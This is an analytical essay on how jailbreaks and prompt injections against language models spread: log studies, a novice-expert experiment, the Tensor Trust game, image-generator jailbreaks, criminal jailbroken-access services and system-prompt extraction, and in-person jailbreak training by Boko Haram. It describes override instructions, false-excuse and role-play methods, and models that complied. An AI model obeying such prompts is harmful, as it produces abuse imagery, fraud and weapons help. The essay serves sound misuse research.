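Creo and colleagues analysed conversations from six public collections. Two of these, LMSYS and WildChat, contain chats with the general public and make up nearly 90% of the total. The others include ShareGPT, a now-closed site where people posted their own conversations, and two collections from events at the hacker conference DEF CON, where people tested models for weaknesses. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side was toxic. About 110,000 conversations, or 5% of the total, met this definition, and a third of those drew a toxic reply.

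The researchers then sampled 103,981 conversations, balanced as far as possible between collections, and measured the complexity of the users' messages in 12 ways. These included length, reading level, variety of vocabulary, how far the text could be compressed (repetitive text compresses well) and how well a small language model could predict the wording.

Creo and colleagues compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary chats using a statistic called Cliff's delta. If one picks a message at random from each group, delta is the chance that the first scores higher minus the chance that it scores lower. It is 0 when neither group tends to score higher and 1 when every message in the first group scores higher than every message in the second. The researchers treated anything below 0.15 as negligible, and 33 of their 36 comparisons fell below it.

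The three exceptions all concern successful jailbreaks, which were longer, more repetitive and less varied in vocabulary than ordinary messages. The largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20. Successful jailbreaks averaged 86 words, compared with 46 for ordinary messages, and when one of each was picked at random, the jailbreak was longer about 60% of the time. People at the DEF CON events didn't write noticeably more complex messages than everyone else.

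This is good evidence that users don't need to write anything elaborate, but weaker evidence about skill, because pasting a long prompt like DAN takes no skill, while a one-sentence trick might take an expert weeks to think of. The researchers also measured each message separately, so a user who pastes in a long jailbreak and then asks ten short questions contributes one unusual message and ten ordinary ones. They didn't separate copied prompts from original ones either, though someone could do this fairly easily by searching the same logs for the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected.

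Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity. They worry that academics could change this by publishing more sophisticated attacks for laypeople to copy. But users may have stayed at that level because they didn't need more complex attacks. The records that show change over time run from April 2023 to May 2024, and for the first half of that period simple role-play still worked well on GPT-3.5.

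The models' replies became less toxic in June 2023, while users' messages stayed about as toxic as before. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and take it as a sign that safeguards were improving. However, Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks worked almost as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March one, so the June update may mainly have made the model more polite to abusive users.

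### An experiment with novices and experts

Logs of this kind don't show how much the users knew about jailbreaking. For *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked them to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. Half gave themselves 5 or less ("novices") and half 6 or more ("experts"). All had used ChatGPT before, and most were between 18 and 25.

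The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Each participant then tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. They could make as many attempts as they liked and received a $15 gift card at the end. Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

Most novices (39 of 46) began by asking for the story directly, and the model refused every time. Nearly half then made small changes, such as telling the model to ignore its restrictions, which also failed. Some then came up with role-play and false excuses on their own. They found one type of excuse that was missing from the 448 online jailbreaks the researchers had collected, and everyone who used it succeeded at least once. The techniques were evidently easy to rediscover in this case, since people who had seen no examples found the same families of technique that were circulating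 online.

The experts mostly imitated jailbreaks they already knew, sometimes even reusing names such as DAN. They got more detailed stories and succeeded more often than the novices, some of whom never succeeded. The paper's summary that users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise" is therefore a bit too strong. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference, but with 46 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

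The participants were also quite persistent, producing at least 766 failed prompts, an average of more than eight each. People trying a jailbreak out of curiosity might well stop sooner, while those with a serious aim might continue for much longer. Yu and colleagues then built a program that had a language model rewrite each failed prompt up to 100 times. Of the 766 prompts, 729 eventually worked, so a novice using the program would have needed to learn almost nothing about jailbreaking.

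These results are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 had weak safeguards by today's standards, and a fake news story is a much milder request than instructions for a weapon. Going by FAR.AI's tests, a novice who had to invent a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would very probably fail, though a persistent one might still make some progress against Grok 4.5. But the experiment tested whether people can invent a jailbreak, and most users in 2026 can instead copy one or download a model that someone else has stripped of its refusals.

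### Players who copied the attacks made on them

Copying is easier to study in Tensor Trust, an online game, because its designers recorded who received each attack and who used it later. The attacks are prompt injections, texts that get a language model to ignore the instructions of whoever set it up. A prompt injection doesn't have to ask for anything that safeguards are meant to block, but like a jailbreak, it is often plain text that anyone can copy.

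In the game, each player protects a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model, and robs other players by sending texts that get those players' models to reply "access granted". Players can read every attack on their own account, along with the model's reply and the money lost. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed the game's records from June 2023 to February 2024. They hypothesised that players are more likely to use an attack if they have received it, that they prefer attacks that worked on them, and that they also repair their defences.

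For each of 245,829 received attacks, the researchers picked up to five texts that had been circulating among similar players in the previous 24 hours but had not reached the player who received the attack. They then checked which of the texts that player used on someone else. Simply comparing players would have been misleading, because attacks were not assigned at random and very active players both receive and send more of them.

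| Attack text | Share that the player used on others within a week |
|---|---|
| Broke the player's defence | 10.0% |
| Revealed the player's access code | 7.4% |
| Nearly worked | 1.0% |
| Failed | 0.72% |
| Circulated but never reached the player | 0.03% |

The results supported all three hypotheses. Across four adjusted comparisons, players were 8.8 to 10 percentage points more likely to reuse an attack that had broken their defence than to use a matched text they had not received. For all received attacks, the difference shrank to about half a percentage point in the strictest comparison, because most of those attacks had failed. In a near-miss, the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued, so the attacker usually got nothing. Players reused near-misses about as rarely as outright failures, which suggests that they copied attacks that had visibly succeeded.

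Copying also worked much better than inventing. Players succeeded 4.1% of the time with texts they were the first to use and 16.4% of the time with texts they had received beforehand. This is unsurprising, because someone who copies a proven attack skips its inventor's failures. Received texts made up only 8.9% of the attacks in this part of the analysis but 23.2% of the successful ones.

Seeing a successful attack doesn't seem to have turned peaceful players into attackers. Players whose defence had just been broken were no more likely to attack somebody in the following week than players who had received a failed attack, but the two groups differed in which text they used. This effect was 0.4 points among players who had attacked nobody in the previous week and 17.4 points among those who had made 50 or more attacks.

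If the same is true of jailbreaks, publishing one mostly helps people who are already trying to misuse models. That would be somewhat reassuring about how many people try a technique, but not about how many succeed. However, attacking others is the point of the game, and only 77 of the 3,244 attackers had received an attack before making their first, so receiving one could have prompted very few of them to start.

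Showing players the attacks also helped them defend themselves. When the owner of a robbed account came back within a week, they changed their defence in 78% of cases and used the same kind of attack on someone else in 45%. After a change, the success rate of similar attacks against that player fell by 24.5 points relative to other defenders. Players changed their defence within a week after only 2,688 of the 12,531 break-ins. The 24.5-point estimate is based on the 203 of these cases with enough attacks before and after the change to compare.

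Chen and colleagues suggest that security tools could describe an attack to its victim without reproducing the text. They haven't tested this, but their data offer some support. Compared with a failed attack, a successful one raised the use of the exact text by 7.3 points but the use of a reworded version by only 2.6. Still, players had little reason to reword text they could copy, and might have made the effort if they had seen only a description.

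The stakes in the game were virtual, the models date from 2023, and the records don't show whether players opened their list of attacks. Players could also have learned the texts elsewhere, for instance in a chat group shared with the attacker. The researchers partly tested this by looking at other texts by the same attacker that the player had never received. Players were no more likely to use those than any other text in circulation, so a shared group is a less likely explanation.

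### A joke prompt for ChatGPT's image generator

In the spring of 2026, a joke prompt that made ChatGPT invent strange pictures spread on social media. Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* credits the prompt to a post on X. The reporter's first attempts with ChatGPT failed, but a variation worked. Google's Gemini produced mostly harmless pictures, but the reporter considered the third so close to illegal that the site would not publish it. People who only wanted to join in the joke could therefore get an image that the safeguards were meant to block.

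Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, had looked at the prompt in early May. According to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, changing a word or two was enough to get realistic images of torture and sexual abuse, although the prompt never asked for those subjects. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports that Mindgard told OpenAI about this in May.

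By 19 June OpenAI had said it had added safeguards against such requests, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). This response took at most seven weeks, but Mindgard found that minor variations of the requests still worked. In mid-July it was still waiting for a repair it considered satisfactory. Mindgard suspects that OpenAI added a simple classifier and left the model unchanged. Outsiders can't confirm this, but blocking particular wordings would let variations through, as it did with DAN.

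Other image jailbreaks have been similarly hard to fix. In February, Mindgard described a different way to get nude images out of ChatGPT and put public figures' faces on them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard got past the fix by adjusting the same prompt, according to Malwarebytes. In October, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reported that researchers had found a method that worked on newer image models from both OpenAI and Google.

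The prompt from May also worked on Grok, though not for everyone. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Mindgard demonstrated it on video, but Grok repeatedly refused when the reporters tried it. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. If one attempt in ten works, for example, a user who gives up after three has a 27% chance of success, while a tester who makes thirty has a 96% chance. A jailbreak that works for a security company may therefore fail for most people who try it casually.

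Many people clearly copied the joke, but it is unclear how many made the harmful change themselves. The accounts of the altered version come from Mindgard and from journalists who followed up its claims. Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from alarming results, but the screenshots and the failed fix are hard to dismiss. The case is good evidence that a popular prompt can be one or two words away from a jailbreak. A developer who scored the altered version low on discoverability because few people had published it would have been wrong, since anyone playing with the joke could have found it by accident.

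### Sexualised images on Grok

Around January 2026, users of X copied each other's requests for Grok to make sexualised images, often of real people who had not agreed to it. This happened on a much larger scale than any known copying of the altered ChatGPT prompt, but most of it involved no jailbreak because the safeguard was largely missing.

According to Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in tests by journalists. Five days later it still did so for 29 of 43, even when the reporters told it that the people shown had not consented. A jailbreak normally hides the reason for refusing, but these reporters stated it openly.

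The non-profit AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and 20,000 of the images. Malwarebytes reported that 53% of the images contained explicit material, mostly of women but in some cases of children. These figures don't show how many people were responsible, because one user can make hundreds of requests, or how many people saw the requests and decided not to join in.

The requests on X were public posts, so anyone who saw one could read the exact wording and often see the result. Tensor Trust players had the same information when they copied the attacks that had robbed them. A newcomer to a jailbreak forum usually has to try several prompts to find one that still works, but on X the picture under the post showed that the request had just worked for someone else.

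Discoverability is not a useful measure of the Grok episode, because there was no technique to discover. Keeping the wording secret would have achieved nothing, since people could have asked in their own words. Grok lacked a working safeguard, so counting the episode as a mass jailbreak would exaggerate what ordinary users can do against a model that has one.

The Grok images also did harm much more directly than most jailbreak outputs do. A sexualised picture of a real woman harms her as soon as somebody posts it, so nearly every success of that kind had a victim. A fake news story harms people only if someone publishes it and readers believe it. Yu and colleagues' participants got GPT-3.5 to write many fake news stories, and presumably none of the stories deceived a reader. Instructions for a weapon lead to harm only if they are correct and the user has materials, some practical ability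 and the intention to hurt people.

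## Jailbroken access sold to criminals

A criminal who can't jailbreak a model can pay somebody who can. The customer usually gets a subscription to a chatbot advertised as answering everything. The seller keeps the technique and does the skilled work of replacing it when it stops working.

Many sellers rent a mainstream model and add a jailbreak prompt to every request. If the developer blocks the prompt, the seller looks for another, and customers may notice only a short interruption. Some sellers use stolen accounts, so a ban affects the account's real owner while the seller switches to another stolen account. Others run a copy of an open-weight model that someone has modified to remove its refusals, and the model's developer cannot patch that copy.

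This kind of packaging is a problem for the low-discoverability defence. Buyers get the effect of a jailbreak without learning the technique, so a technique that only one person knows can serve thousands of people. An assessor who asked only how many people could find the technique would miss nearly all of its users. How much this matters depends on whether the services work and how many criminals use them.

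### WormGPT and its rivals in 2023

WormGPT, the best-known early service, went on sale in July 2023 for €109 a month. It offered malicious code, scam websites and phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) traced 84 payments, totalling $28,325, to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses over less than two months. Unless WormGPT also took money in other ways, it had few customers, although the paper calls this revenue "staggering".

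Some of those customers probably got nothing. The researchers paid for WormGPT and two rivals, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, but never received access to any of them. Other buyers complained on forums that the same had happened to them. WormGPT's seller soon announced its closure and blamed media pressure.

The researchers use "Malla" to mean a malicious service built on a language model. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums by searching for terms related to language models, but only 25 advertised a Malla. Those 25 covered 14 services, most of which appeared in July and August 2023. The researchers obtained nine of the services, seven by paying and two as free samples.

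None of the nine services seems to have had its own language model. Three ran on GPT-3.5, and three ran on older OpenAI models that would answer almost anything. One used an uncensored open-weight model, and the other two were essentially jailbreak prompts for sale. One service cost $64.98 a month, and its hidden prompt closely resembled one that anybody could copy for free from Jailbreak Chat.

The services' output was mostly poor. Code from the best service compiled about two-thirds of the time, while code from the worst compiled 5% of the time. Higher prices didn't reliably buy better quality, since a $10 service easily outperformed one that cost $120 a month. The researchers also asked for attacks on two known flaws in a piece of call-centre software. They ran the 22 programs that compiled, and none worked. In a survey of 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing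 emails but only 69% of ordinary phishing emails from before ChatGPT.

Lin and colleagues also found 198 free chatbots on FlowGPT and Poe, a similar site, that would produce malicious content. These probably reached many more people than the paid services. The ones on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, versus about 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary chatbots. But the researchers had narrowed their search with a filter for sexual and offensive text, so much of this use may have been unrelated to cybercrime.

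The prompts were hidden in 55 of the 198, but the researchers extracted 54 of them by asking for the instructions. Someone who sells access to a jailbreak prompt may therefore struggle to keep it secret from customers, including a developer who buys a subscription.

By March 2024 only four of the nine paid services still worked. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the old models they ran on. Lin and colleagues had reported the 198 free chatbots in the autumn of 2023, but 150 were still available on the sites that hosted them.

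### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft sued a group that sold access to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft alleges that members of the group, which it calls Storm-2139, collected customers' login credentials exposed in public sources, altered what the AI services would do, and resold the access with detailed instructions. The buyers mostly wanted sexual images, often of celebrities.

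Microsoft divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them at several price levels; and users, who needed neither an account nor a jailbreak. Microsoft's account controls also did little at first, because the requests appeared to come from legitimate customers.

Microsoft discovered the abuse in July 2024, according to the cybersecurity news site teiss. That December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The complaint was sealed until mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. In the meantime, the court let Microsoft seize a website central to the business. On 27 February 2025, Microsoft announced the names of four defendants, who were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their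 names to protect possible criminal investigations.

The seizure disrupted the group. Members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others apparently wrote to the lawyers to blame each other. One of these members claimed that a single service had more than 3,500 users, but may have exaggerated to get a rival into trouble.

Microsoft also argues that the case is a powerful deterrent, but its only evidence is the reaction of people it had already sued. Others kept selling access to AI models, and in March 2026 black-market keys for Claude cost $4. A lawsuit works best against a supply chain that depends on a few identifiable people and a website within reach of a court. It would be much less useful against someone running an uncensored model on a rented machine, and a Virginia judgment would be hard to enforce in Iran.

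### The market of 2026

The WormGPT name outlived the original service. The security company Cato Networks found that newer versions were adaptations of existing models (The Record, 2025). Cato traced them to Grok and to a model from the French company Mistral, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. The going price was €60 a month, according to Red Hot Cyber's *“Jailbreak as a Service” is Coming* (2025). By 2026, several unrelated sellers were using the WormGPT name, and some took buyers' money and supplied nothing (CSO Online, 2026).

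Security companies described three newer products in the summer of 2026.

| Product | First seen or reported | Price | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no refusals | August | $12.99 to $99 a month, with a limited free tier | Mainly Grok |
| Automatic scanner for website flaws | June | Free to the first 50 testers | Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5 |
| Uncensored chatbot | August | $35 to $75 a month on a forum, $22 to $47.14 on its own site | Possibly Qwen |

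According to ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, the website code for the Grok-based chatbot included a list of suppliers, with Grok as the main source of answers, even though the seller advertised the chatbot as more than a jailbreak on somebody else's model. The service added a block of instructions to every request, telling the model to ignore its restrictions. ThreatDown's researchers obtained the full text of these instructions by asking the chatbot for it, much as Lin and colleagues had done in 2023.

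The site claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If both figures are true, users sent an average of about eight messages each, which seems more like curiosity than steady criminal work. ThreatDown did not report how good the answers were or what users did with them.

ThreatDown argues that such a service is hard to shut down because about a dozen companies supply its hosting, payments, search and models, and each sees only its own part. That is true of the website as a whole, but the seller relies heavily on Grok for its answers. Grok's developer could presumably search its logs for the block of instructions and close the account, which would force the seller to find another account or another model. This wouldn't end the business permanently, but it could make it much less reliable.

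*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking seller called Trim, who joined a cybercrime forum on 13 March and posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus, hoping to build a reputation. Another member confirmed in a detailed reply that the methods worked. On 21 June Trim returned with a scanner that combines Claude with fourteen conventional security tools and produces a report about a website in under ten minutes.

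Trim therefore packaged the techniques within 100 days of publication, though he had probably been using them earlier, since he claimed in March that his income already depended on them. Maor, who works for Cato, calls the result a commercial platform, but Trim was still giving away access and looking for partners to help him make money from it, so it is unclear whether anybody had paid. Maor also doesn't report testing the scanner. The conventional tools, which need no jailbreak, may do much of the scanning.

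Trim said that the scanner's instructions to Claude came partly from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5. Maor considers this enormously significant, because attackers who know a model's exact rules can look for ways around them. He probably overstates its significance, since the scanner runs on Opus 4.8, and knowing Fable 5's system prompt doesn't switch off the separate classifiers that block cybersecurity requests.

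The third product is meant to replace jailbreaks. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found it advertised on 24 August. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this and thinks, with low confidence, that the service is built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control somebody else's computer, it supplied the code. They did not run the code, so they confirmed only that the service did not refuse the request.

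Such a product stays usable longer than a jailbreak, but its customers may get weaker answers than from the best hosted models. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that, at the end of 2025, the market was consolidating around long-lasting sellers of jailbroken commercial models. The service Sophos found might be an early sign of a change, but one advertisement isn't enough to establish that.

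### Claims and offers after Fable 5's release

On 10 June 2026, one day after Anthropic released Fable 5, a Russian-speaking user of a dark-web forum claimed to have extracted its system prompt and bypassed its restrictions on security topics. According to ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, dated 16 June, the user posted a demonstration and a complete jailbreak file. On Telegram, ZeroFox found offers of jailbreaks for the older Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but none for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

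This fits the idea that claims appear much sooner than working products. Somebody who wants attention needs one impressive answer, and can stop once they have a screenshot. A seller needs a jailbreak that keeps working on whatever the customers ask, or the customers will want their money back. (The sellers who never deliver anything are an exception.)

However, ZeroFox's report is only weak evidence for a delay. The Telegram offer it describes in most detail dates from 8 June, before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic took the model offline on 12 June, so sellers had only three days to supply a working product. Offers made after the model returned in July would be a much better test.

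Anthropic's (2026) report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 describes criminals using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. This suggests that jailbreaks for the best-defended models had not become a common criminal product by August 2026. But Fable 5 was available for only about two months of that period, and Anthropic can only report the misuse it noticed.

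The source of the forum user's technique is also unclear. Pliny published his own claim about Fable 5 the same day, and he too had supposedly extracted the system prompt. Either the forum user copied him, and a hobbyist's post reached a criminal forum within hours, or two people made similar discoveries within a day of the release. If the techniques worked, either possibility would be a problem for anyone relying on obscurity for protection.

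### How much criminals use these services

The anti-ransomware company Halcyon counted 1,486 posts offering AI tools in February 2026, up from 38 in December, according to CSO Online. The count also includes tools for identity fraud, and one seller can post the same advertisement hundreds of times.

The best evidence on buyers comes from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched the archive for discussions of AI since the release of ChatGPT. They found 97,895 threads up to December 2025 and analysed about 3,200 of them closely, then added a smaller sample of threads up to 10 July 2026.

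Forum users were interested in chatbots sold for crime, and many asked for free access. But the researchers found hardly any discussion of what the chatbots were useful for, and no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully. There were fewer than 25 threads about WormGPT at any one time. When the sellers of one heavily publicised service closed it, they admitted that anybody could get the same results or better from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak.

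Jailbreaks for mainstream models had also become harder to find and quicker to fail. After late 2024, users complained that most worked for only a few days or a week, whereas some popular prompts in 2023 had lasted for most of a year. This should make subscriptions more attractive, since the seller has to find replacements, but it also makes them harder to supply honestly. In 2026 Hughes and colleagues saw a notable rise in fake offers of Claude access. Rapid7 (2026) likewise found that many criminal AI services were short-lived, deceptive or old products under new names, although it thinks the demand is real.

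Uptake has been modest partly because forums already offer beginners plenty of ready-made scripts, which are easier to use. A person who can't program may find a working script more useful than a chatbot whose mistakes they can't correct. Experienced criminals did benefit from AI, but mainly by using it for ordinary programming, which rarely requires a jailbreak.

Much fraud doesn't require a jailbroken model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, that used ordinary ChatGPT accounts and one business customer's access. The scammers used the models to write advertisements, translate messages and keep records on their victims. OpenAI estimates that they were defrauding hundreds of people a month, though this estimate relies on what the scammers typed. Each request for a translation or a flirtatious message can look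 innocent, so a criminal has little reason to pay extra for a model that never refuses.

Researchers disagree about how much safeguards hinder criminals. Hughes and colleagues at Cambridge conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to keep beginners from misusing models on a large scale. But Cisco Talos, which studied how attackers used AI, found that safeguards did little to stop them. Attackers mostly told a model that they had permission, and it complied. One attacker who was refused switched to an uncensored model and carried on. Both findings could be right if Talos mostly saw people who had already got past the safeguards, while Hughes and colleagues also saw those who had given up.

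Talos agrees with the Cambridge team that an attacker's skill largely determines how useful AI is. Anthropic has some evidence against this. The least skilled attackers in its data used about 16 distinct hacking techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. The gap was apparently this small because AI could carry out the technical steps for the less skilled attackers. But a beginner can try 16 techniques without any of them working, so this is better evidence that AI helps beginners attempt more than that it helps them succeed.

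The Cambridge study could well underestimate use, because it covers only forums that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues reply that if these tools were transforming cybercrime, people would be selling add-ons and guides on the open forums. They found no serious tools for sale there that made meaningful use of language models. Trim's scanner looks like a counterexample, but it appeared only three weeks before their data ends and may not have been on a forum they covered.

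Most of the more alarming evidence comes from companies that sell protection. ThreatDown, for example, announced its wider report on criminal AI with a warning that organisations had about six months to prepare. ThreatDown also concluded that most "criminal AI" is a jailbreak on a mainstream model, resold access or a product that doesn't exist, according to SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act*. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason to be sceptical of forecasts and of claims that anyone can now be a hacker, though it doesn't make ThreatDown's findings about the Grok-based chatbot wrong, since those rest on the site's own code. AI developers have the opposite incentive, because they benefit from reporting that their newest safeguards held.

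Prices might eventually be a more neutral measure. Hughes and colleagues suggest using them to track services that make nude images of real women, one of which charged $1 a picture in 2023. If safeguards get stronger, such services should cost more, because customers can't easily get the same thing elsewhere. For chatbots, the fall from €109 a month for WormGPT to $12.99 for the Grok-based service is weak evidence that jailbroken access has become much easier to supply, because $12.99 buys only about 200 messages and some of WormGPT's customers paid €109 for nothing. A useful comparison would need the price of the same working service over several years, and few of these services have lasted that long.

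## Boko Haram and jailbreak methods taught in person

Jailbreaks also spread through in-person teaching. Former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeastern Nigeria, say that foreign operatives came to their camps from about 2023 and taught selected commanders how to get past chatbots' safeguards. The movement then set up its own teams to do this for the rest of its members. Most of those members would probably never have found a jailbreak on a forum.

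Boko Haram emerged in the early 2000s, and the conflict has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The group's two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the international Islamic State network, and Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS), which does not.

### Interviews with 27 former members

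The evidence comes from *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study that Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published on 10 July 2026. She interviewed 27 former members of the two factions face to face in northeastern Nigeria. There were 57 interviews, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, or about two per person. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, writes that she held them in summer 2025 and early 2026. (Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to between 2023 and 2025, but that is the period the interviewees were talking about.)

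Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade. According to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she said this experience made the interviews possible, though getting people to talk still took a lot of trust-building. She interviewed former members she could reach who were willing to talk, including several former commanders. They can explain how the training worked, but a group selected this way can't be used to estimate what share of Boko Haram received it.

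The former members said that the factions used six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) to plan attacks, work out afterwards what had gone wrong, improve explosives and maintain weapons captured from the army. In the podcast discussion *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich said that commanders with an unfamiliar weapon used to wait for advice from contacts abroad or a visit from a trainer, but could get an answer from a chatbot at once.

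Much of this required no jailbreak. In the most widely reported example, fighters asked how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around army bases, and someone could ask about such jumps for harmless reasons. The chatbots sometimes refused to answer questions about explosives, but former members described these refusals as manageable.

### From foreign trainers to ordinary fighters

ISWAP members described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025. HSToday reports that about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session. The trainers handed out laptops and explained how to write prompts and jailbreak a model. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) retells a former commander's account of dozens of men around a big screen, listening to foreigners they called "the white guys". The laptops already had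 encryption software and VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from.

After the trainers left, commanders could still get help online, including when a chatbot refused a request. JAS members said they had also received training, but through different jihadist contacts.

Both factions then created AI units of between five and 20 people each, according to ASIS. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, quoting The New Humanitarian, says the units drew on trusted senior and technical members such as bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. The units asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice and trained other commanders, so the factions no longer depended entirely on visitors. Members disguised their purpose and used several accounts to get past safeguards.

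| Group | What it received | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Selected commanders and fighters | Laptops, lessons in prompting and jailbreaking | Foreign operatives |
| AI units | Help with accounts and paid subscriptions | Contacts outside Nigeria |
| Other commanders | Training and advice | AI units |
| Ordinary fighters | Answers only | Commanders and AI units |

Only commanders of middle rank and above could use the chatbots themselves. The factions have similar rules for phones and the internet because, as Juelich said on the podcast, they rely heavily on coercion and don't trust their foot soldiers. A fighter passed his question up to someone with access, and the answer came back down. He could benefit from a jailbreak without knowing it existed, as could customers of the criminal chatbots that hide their prompts.

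### A route that forum monitoring misses

The former commander in Chow's account said that he first saw OpenAI's logo at the training session. He probably hadn't searched Discord for jailbreaks beforehand, and he didn't need to, because somebody else in the network had found the methods and could teach them to a whole room.

In-person teaching is a serious problem for any discoverability score that assumes each attacker searches alone. If one person in a thousand could find a technique, an organisation with thousands of members and contacts might well include such a person, who could then teach the rest. Teaching also reduces the need for skill, one of the four conditions the low-discoverability defence depends on.

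Secrecy, another of those conditions, helped the attackers. The factions restricted who could use the chatbots and had no reason to publish their methods, so attackers could use the techniques without developers learning about them.

Public discussion was also misleading. Juelich said on the podcast that jihadist supporters argued online about whether AI was un-Islamic, partly because developers had trained it on Western voices and faces. Observers concluded that jihadist groups were adopting AI slowly, but her interviewees said ISWAP's commanders were already attending lessons. The public learned about those lessons in July 2026, about three years after they began.

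Developers were in a better position than forum monitors because the prompts still went to hosted models, and they suspended some of the accounts. But a group that hides its location and spreads its questions over six chatbots can look like unrelated customers of several companies. Juelich proposes a centre where companies and governments combine what they notice, which might reveal such a group much sooner. The companies would first have to agree on which customer data they could share.

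Far-right extremists had already shared jailbreaks, but online. *Say It's Only Fictional* (2024), a study by Bàrbara Molas and Heron Lopes for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, describes how they shared ways around the safeguards of image generators and chatbots. Such sharing continues. DW reports that two researchers from Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats, found supporters of Islamic State and the far right discussing AI in messaging channels. On Telegram, where other people sell jailbreaks, extremists were exchanging prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

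Online sharing can reach far more people than in-person lessons, but researchers and developers can read at least some of it. The Nigerian lessons left no online posts, and Juelich reconstructed them only by talking to people who had been there.

This doesn't show that the trainers taught anything rare. It is unclear where they learned their methods, and in 2023 and 2024 they could have copied many simple jailbreaks from public websites. Disguising one's purpose is one of the most common kinds of jailbreak, and novices in Yu and colleagues' experiment thought of false excuses without help. The Boko Haram case is therefore decent evidence that jailbreaks spread through teaching, but not that a hard-to-find one has. A technique that needs constant adjustment would be harder to teach in one session, though a permanent unit with online support might be able to teach it.

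It is also unclear how many other groups have had such lessons. According to ASIS, Juelich's report argues that similar training has "likely reached other affiliates" because Islamic State spreads technical skills across its branches. That is an inference, though a reasonable one given how the network has taught weapons and tactics.

Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar who took part in the podcast, said drone skills have spread in a similar way within the Somali group Al-Shabaab. Members learned to use drones from the Houthis in Yemen and are now training other members. Even with this way of teaching new skills, Al-Shabaab seems to be behind the Nigerian factions on AI. Bacon thinks this is partly because it is already busy learning about drones and partly because American air strikes have made it wary of phones and the internet.

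### How reliable the accounts are

The interviewees were recalling events from one to three years earlier. Such memories are better evidence that a training session took place than of what a chatbot wrote in reply to a particular question. There are also at most 27 independent accounts, not 57, and fewer if several people were describing the same session. There is very little evidence for the end of the period, as eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that only one of the former militants could speak about AI use in 2025.

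Former fighters may also have reasons to distort their accounts. They might exaggerate how advanced their unit was to seem important, or say that somebody else typed the questions because they fear prosecution. Interviewing people twice helps catch contradictions but doesn't remove a consistent bias. But members of rival factions independently described similar training and units, and they are unlikely to have agreed on a story.

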